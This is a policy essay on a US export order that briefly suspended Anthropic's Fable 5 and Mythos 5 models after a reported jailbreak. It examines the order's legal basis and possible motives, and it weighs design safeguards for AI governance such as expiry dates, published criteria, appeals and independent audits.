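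The Commerce Department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, using only the model's answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of this, so the department could cite the company's own complaints. The essay replies that the law already deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of extraction as a release for models but not for object code.

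Rozenshtein suggests the government could argue instead that a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology. An answer clearly reaches the user, so this argument avoids the question of release. But Lutnick named the models in his letter and did not mention particular answers, and a ban on all use would also block answers such as recipes and homework help. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

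The two analyses differ in tone partly because of timing. Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, when he had to infer its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and the Harvard Law Review essay, written with the text available, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The order was legally strongest where it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights, but Lutnick dropped that part first, in his 26 June letter. He may have realized that the company needed those employees to fix the safeguards.

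### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the order exceeded the 2018 export statute. The company also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which the separate emergency powers law protects from trade controls.

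Lutnick lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge decided whether using a model is an export, so the department can cite its June letter as an example of how it reads the law, and a future challenger has no judgment to cite against it. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects that any later administration will still be able to use such orders against any company that becomes inconvenient. An order that ends within weeks is also hard to challenge in court, because the people it harms lose their reason to sue before a judge can rule.

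### Did Anthropic's warnings make the order possible?

Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but still called the order a significant escalation by the government. Just Security quotes both.

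Sacks used Anthropic's warnings more directly. According to Coinlive, he argued that the company had itself described Mythos as a "cyber weapon" that needed regulation, so it was responsible for fixing the hole in the safeguards. The argument is effective because a company that has called its model too dangerous for general release cannot easily describe a route to that model as trivial. Anthropic did not quite do that, since it maintained that Amazon's technique gave no access to Mythos-level abilities, but the distinction was hard to explain quickly.

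The order's legal power came from the export statute Congress passed in 2018. Lutnick's letter did not rely on the unenforced Diffusion Rule, and the bureau had already used "is informed" letters for chips. Amodei's essay appeared two days before the order but probably did not cause it. Amazon's report is enough to explain the timing, and Anthropic had been asking for stronger rules for years.

Officials would probably have learned about the model's abilities without Anthropic's public warnings, because since 2024 the company had let government testers examine its models before release. The warnings mattered more for the public justification, because they let the administration present a drastic step as close to what the company had recommended.

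### A power without its safeguards

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime, as many safety advocates wanted, but "the worst version of one". A comparison with Amodei's proposal supports the point:

| | Amodei's proposal, 10 June | The order, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model above a compute threshold | Two named models from one company |
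| Trigger | An assessment by a qualified third party | A jailbreak that another company found |
| Legal basis | A new statute | Export law from 2018 |
| Protection against abuse | Limits on purpose, and measures against favouritism | A licence application, with no published criteria |

Anthropic made the same comparison on the night of the order. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not follow such a process.

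The comparison shows that the administration took a power similar to the one advocates wanted, but it does not show that their requests were the reason. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. According to Axios, Sacks secured that disclaimer because he thought licences would help the largest laboratories capture their regulator. Having just rejected the advocates' main proposal, the administration was probably not acting on their advice.

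### A safety measure with the wrong tool

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks officials may have had a real safety concern and used export control because no better law was available. The emergency powers act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, not to recall a product, and no agency can recall an AI model as a drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export law was quick to use but applied only to foreigners. In the 1990s, the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while letting Americans use it freely.

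The sequence of events supports this explanation. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans, and turned to export law when that failed. They allowed Mythos 5 back to approved organizations before they allowed Fable 5 back to the public, and lifted the remaining controls once Anthropic had a new classifier. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary for Centre Law Group, also defends the speed, arguing that if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous ability, it is cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

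Nationality was a poor test of danger, though, since the order covered a security engineer at a French hospital but not an American criminal. Many European politicians took the order as proof that Washington could cut them off at will. Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, thinks that reading is wrong because Americans lost the models too.

The evidence of danger was also weak. The *New York Times* reported that some officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. It also reported that the National Security Agency had no part in the decision. This is stronger evidence that the officials judged poorly than that they were insincere.

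### Safety as a pretext

R Street and CEPA put more weight on the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use. CEPA sees a pattern in which the government increases the pressure whenever Anthropic says no. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Lutnick did not restrict GPT-5.5, although it had the same capability that had caused the alarm.

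In August a federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling makes a political motive for the June order more believable, but it concerned a different department and a different law, and an appeals court upheld the other designation.

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). A denial from the administration is weak evidence, but other facts support it. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of similar abilities, despite being on much better terms with the company. An administration that wanted to cripple Anthropic would hardly have restored both models within three weeks, while Anthropic was preparing to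 go public.

The administration did gain concessions from the dispute. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research. The administration would have wanted these concessions whether it was seeking control over the company or worried about hacking.

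Of the three explanations, a sincere safety measure that used the wrong tool fits the events best. It accounts for the first request, the order in which the models came back and the similar treatment of OpenAI. It does not fully explain the export order's severity. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a weekend to respond instead of 90 minutes, so the feud probably made the response to a real worry more damaging. Internal records could show how much, but the administration has not published any.

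### The four questions

Lutnick's department reused its own licensing system and the type of letter it had sent to restrict chip sales. It took mainly facts and arguments from AI governance, namely Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do and the growing acceptance that a government may stop a dangerous model.

The department would have had the same legal power, or the same doubtful claim to it, if nobody had published a safety evaluation. So *k*, the share of the harm that depends on the earlier instruments, is close to zero for the authority. It is somewhat higher for the decision to act, because officials might have taken a report about buggy code less seriously if Anthropic had described the model behind it less vividly. But if a developer had kept quiet about such abilities, software makers would have had no warning. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that early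 access to Mythos Preview helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release.

The order partly served the aim of safety, because it led to stronger safeguards and closer testing. But it also took a useful tool away from defenders for 18 days, and it gave other developers a reason to describe their models' dangers less frankly, which would work against safety for much longer.

Neither the testing agreements nor Executive Order 14409 specified what should follow a bad result, which made improvisation more likely. The government had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch but had no agreed procedure for a flaw found afterwards. Amodei's proposal would have supplied part of that procedure, but Congress had not enacted it, and the export statute let Lutnick act by letter in an afternoon.

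## Design choices that make reuse harder

Better drafting of the early AI instruments would not have prevented Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export order against Anthropic, because his power came from an older statute. Drafters can limit only the later use of what they create themselves, such as a testing team or a store of confidential reports. They have eight main ways to do this, and each has a cost:

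| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Turning a safety rule or body to another aim, such as political tests | Officials may be unable to respond to a danger nobody foresaw |
| Expiry date | Keeping a power after the reason for it has gone | Repeated fights over renewal, and a gap if renewal fails |
| Published criteria | Favouring allies or singling out critics | Developers can aim to score just below the limit |
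| Right of appeal | Punishing a company on weak evidence | Delay, which rich companies can exploit |
| Duty to publish findings | Hiding or altering inconvenient results | Some findings help attackers |
| Separate bodies to set and apply a standard | Bending a standard to catch or spare one company | More money, staff and time |
| Limits on sharing data between agencies | Using a confidential safety report in an unrelated dispute | An agency that could act on a warning may never see it |
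| Basis in statute | Rewriting a body's mission by announcement | Slow to pass and slow to correct |

### Purpose clauses and statutes

In its article on governance misspecification, the Institute for Law & AI advises lawmakers to state a rule's purpose in the rule itself. A 1998 American copyright law shows why. It banned any "technology" or "service" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the congressmen behind the law, said its drafters had aimed at "black boxes", physical devices with almost no lawful use. The boxes never appeared, and pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to that software and even to web links leading to it, despite concerns about free speech. Coble's explanation did not prevent this, because the ban's wording was much broader.

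A stated purpose does little to prevent reuse if officials can fit almost anything within it. President Trump, for example, declared the trade deficit an "unusual and extraordinary threat". An explicit prohibition is harder to get around. A law could, for example, forbid a testing body to score a model's political opinions. The no-licence clause in Executive Order 14409 is also a prohibition, but it doesn't prevent informal pressure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the order's review periods and trusted-partner stage could become requirements in practice.

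Putting the US safety institute's mission in a statute would have kept a commerce secretary from rewriting it by announcement. But the emergency powers act and the Defense Production Act are also statutes, and their broad wording gave presidents more room to act than any AI order has. Bad statutes also last, as unions found when courts applied the Sherman Act to them.

### Expiry dates

Supporters of expiry dates, or sunset clauses, hope that a deadline will make legislators reconsider a power once the panic has passed. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, makes this case using the 2001 law that authorized force against those behind the September 11 attacks and the 2002 law that authorized force against Iraq, neither of which had an end date. Lauenroth argues that expiry dates would almost certainly have produced a narrower counterterrorism law over time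 and removed the potential for later abuse of the Iraq law. The article's example of a sunset that works is the one on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance power that Congress has to keep renewing and therefore keeps debating.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, reached the opposite conclusion, that sunset clauses help overbroad laws pass and do little to end them. Expiry dates in counterterrorism laws reassured legislators who worried about civil liberties, but Congress did not seriously reconsider the laws when they came up for renewal, partly because presidents dominate policy in that area.

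Evidence from other countries mostly supports Berman. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) looked at the Australian intelligence agency's powers to question and detain people and, based on past renewals, expected the coming deadline to have little effect. In Britain, both houses of Parliament must debate and approve the renewal of some counterterrorism powers, but according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, these debates do not always amount to a real review of whether a power is lawful and effective.

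Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the claim that expiry dates help laws to pass. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or public health insurance. The law had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation, and its content was liberal, conservative or neutral. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Berman's worry therefore seems justified for some voters and some laws, though members of the public reading about health policy may not behave like legislators after an attack.

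American states have used sunset laws to review whole agencies since the 1970s. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* associates these laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That figure is hard to believe, and it shrinks when the researchers compare only well-matched states. The study also measures economic growth, not the misuse of powers. Its more useful finding is that expiry dates seem to work only when legislators might let something lapse, which requires an active vote to renew and no automatic extensions.

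The Defense Production Act has to be renewed periodically, but the powers that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use have survived every renewal. Expiry dates suit parts of an instrument that the government could do without. For example, a compute threshold could lapse after three years unless officials justified a new number. Setting an expiry date for a whole testing body would be riskier, since its experts might leave before Congress voted on renewal.

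### Courts and appeals

Individual cases suggest that courts limit the reuse of powers, but unreliably and late. Read literally, the main American hacking law made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts eventually rejected this reading, but only after prosecutors had charged several people under it. Lawsuits over the emergency tariffs, the Pentagon's label for Anthropic and the June export order were also slow or inconclusive.

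A right of appeal written for AI would have to be much faster, because a few weeks can be a large part of a model's time at the frontier. It would also need limits on who can use it. Opponents delayed wind farms with environmental lawsuits that they usually lost, and a competitor could delay a new model the same way. Restricting appeals to the developer would prevent that, but it would leave a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the export order, with no remedy.

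### Criteria, findings and confidential reports

For drugs, cars and environmental permits, the US government publishes its criteria, takes public comment and keeps records that courts or journalists can later examine. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even with the hacking test classified, officials could tell Congress how many models they had designated and how long each review took.

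A duty to publish would have made it harder for the White House to halt the testing center's reports in 2026. Such a duty needs an exception for dangerous details, but a carelessly written exception could cover everything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has a sensible rule for companies, and the same rule could also apply to governments. A developer may remove sensitive material from a document it has to publish, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why.

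The Illinois act is less careful about where confidential reports go. State officials must restrict developers' reports on the internal use of their models to staff who need them, but may forward reports of serious incidents to the federal government. Before forwarding one, they must consider trade secrets and security, but not whether the recipient is in a dispute with the developer. An honest report to Illinois could therefore reach a federal department that wants to punish the developer. Lawmakers could let agencies share such reports as warnings but forbid their use in unrelated cases. A complete ban on sharing would be worse, because the agency that could repair a vulnerable system might never learn of the flaw.

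### Separating testers from those with a stake in the result

The best evidence for any of the eight safeguards comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

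The Gujarat experiment was randomized and measured the outcome people cared about, which is rare in research on regulation. But it tested only a defence against industry, so it cannot confirm that separating the body that writes a standard from the body that applies it also makes political misuse harder. It should, because an official would need both bodies to cooperate.

### One designation decision, redesigned

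A proposal that Mingyan (Iris) Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026 would add such a separation to Executive Order 14409. It would also have NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners". The organization's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives the plan in full. Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws and offers it to the government for assessment:

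| Stage | Under the order | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark | No change |
| Testing the model | Government agencies assess it | The Defense Department assigns the work to a research centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly |
| Reporting the result | The order sets no form of report | The centre reports whether the model exceeds each standard, does not, or is undetermined, and explains its methods and their limits |
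| Deciding | The NSA's director designates the model or does not | The same director decides, with the centre's report |
| Choosing early users | The developer and the government choose, without published criteria | They choose under criteria that NIST publishes after taking comments |

The research centres are federally funded laboratories run by universities or nonprofit organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer could not influence them by promising future business. A centre would test the model on an isolated system and keep complete logs.

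Even if the centre found that a model exceeded none of the standards, the director could still designate it, for example because its developer had annoyed the administration. The order already directs him to consult others, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, as the think tank IAPS notes, but none of them can stop him. Under the proposal, though, he would have to overrule a written technical report that a congressional committee could later demand. This written record is probably the most valuable part of the plan.

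The criteria for trusted partners would then limit who got the model. An applicant might have to show that it protects critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. Its commercial advantage would have to be in proportion to the public benefit. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify it but could not be the reason for choosing it. Liu cites as a warning a partnership that CISA started in 2021 without clear membership rules. Its first members were mostly very large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and CISA's own advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. CISA may have chosen these companies because they run much of the infrastructure it wanted to protect, but outsiders could not tell whether it had favoured them.

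The benchmark and the centre's report would remain classified, the developer would still have no right of appeal, and participation would still be voluntary. The White House could still ask a company to wait, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department could still use export law.

The centres would also be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which would assign their work, pay for it and receive the reports. The department, which includes the NSA, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Having another agency assign the work would be safer for developers, though the centres' existing contracts make the Defense Department the quickest choice. Liu also sees an advantage in the centres building capacity that the government could reuse for later AI tasks. A future official could turn that capacity to a different aim, and Liu acknowledges that the Government Accountability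 Office has raised concerns about mission creep at such centres.

Liu estimates that the program would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million in each later year, initially for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. That is roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation in later years. Writing the criteria would cost another $2.5 million. The government could instead spend the lowest annual estimate, $20 million, on tripling the $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's testing center. Liu responds that campaigners have already asked for more money for the center without success, and that the order keeps these decisions within national security agencies.

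### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, defined by the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53, to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those in the EU's Digital Services Act and sees them as a possible move from disclosure to outside verification.

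The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act and its own published safety framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A state fund that assigned and paid auditors would remove that incentive.

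An audit also cannot make a weak framework strong, since a company that drops a safeguard from its framework can still pass.

The state gains little power that a hostile official could misuse. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, although the company must keep one for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. This protects developers from a governor looking for material to use against them, but it also prevents a conscientious regulator from checking whether the redactions hide something serious. Under the Senate-passed bill (Illinois General Assembly), only the attorney general can sue over a failure to have an audit, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

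From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is a simple registration for now, but a later legislature could turn it into a licence by adding a condition, such as passing a government test. Political scientists would call this layering.

### Safeguards bind friends as well

Limits on the US institute bind a commerce secretary who shares its founders' aims as much as one who does not. If the founders had restricted it to biological weapons in 2023, nobody could have told its staff to test political content, but the restriction would also have ruled out tests of hacking ability, which became the most urgent danger in 2026.

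The break-even model gives a rough way to judge this. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *h* of the harm that depends on the testing body, but also costs a share *g* of the body's benefit. It is worth having if

*h*(1 − *p*)*kc* > *gpb*

With the earlier invented numbers (*p* = 0.5, *b* = 1, *c* = 2) and *k* = 0.2, a safeguard that reduces the benefit by a tenth has to prevent more than a quarter of the harm to be worthwhile. If *k* = 1, it has to prevent more than a twentieth. Where officials could have done most of the damage without the body, a safeguard makes sense only if it reduces the benefit very little or is very effective. Published criteria and a duty to explain redactions barely reduce the benefit. A long appeal before any action would reduce it much more, because a body that had to wait two months could do nothing in the meantime about a model that attackers were already using.

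Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by letting officials act first but requiring them to justify the action soon afterwards. American federal judges already have a similar power in urgent cases. They can order someone to stop an activity before hearing their side, but the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI statute could let officials withdraw a model immediately and require an independent panel to confirm the decision within two weeks. It would also have to bar officials from issuing a second order on the same evidence. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, so under this rule he would have had to defend Amazon's jailbreak report to a panel outside the administration.

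### Acting early or waiting

Governor Pritzker made the political case for acting early when he signed the Illinois act. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar laws but had "so far been unwilling", and that the alternative was to let a few companies escape accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. Liu adds a practical reason, that changing a procedure gets more expensive once agencies have built their work around it. The June export order supports both arguments, because officials acted even though they lacked a suitable statute.

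Berman's research supports waiting. She advises people who care about civil liberties not to accept a sweeping power in exchange for an expiry date, because the power will probably outlive the emergency. Another reason to wait is that AI changes faster than copying technology did, so a detailed AI law written today could become outdated sooner than the 1998 copyright law did.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of instrument. Berman writes about powers that governments use against people, while most of the Illinois act imposes duties on companies. A flawed audit rule wastes companies' money and may lead the public to trust a poor report, whereas an official can use a flawed power to block models to shut down a critic's business. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for audits, incident reports and published test results, where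 legislators can start with imperfect rules. A blocking power needs criteria, a time limit and an appeal process from the first day. Waiting for a perfect version is also risky, however, because an administration that wants to stop a model during an emergency will look for an older law without these safeguards.
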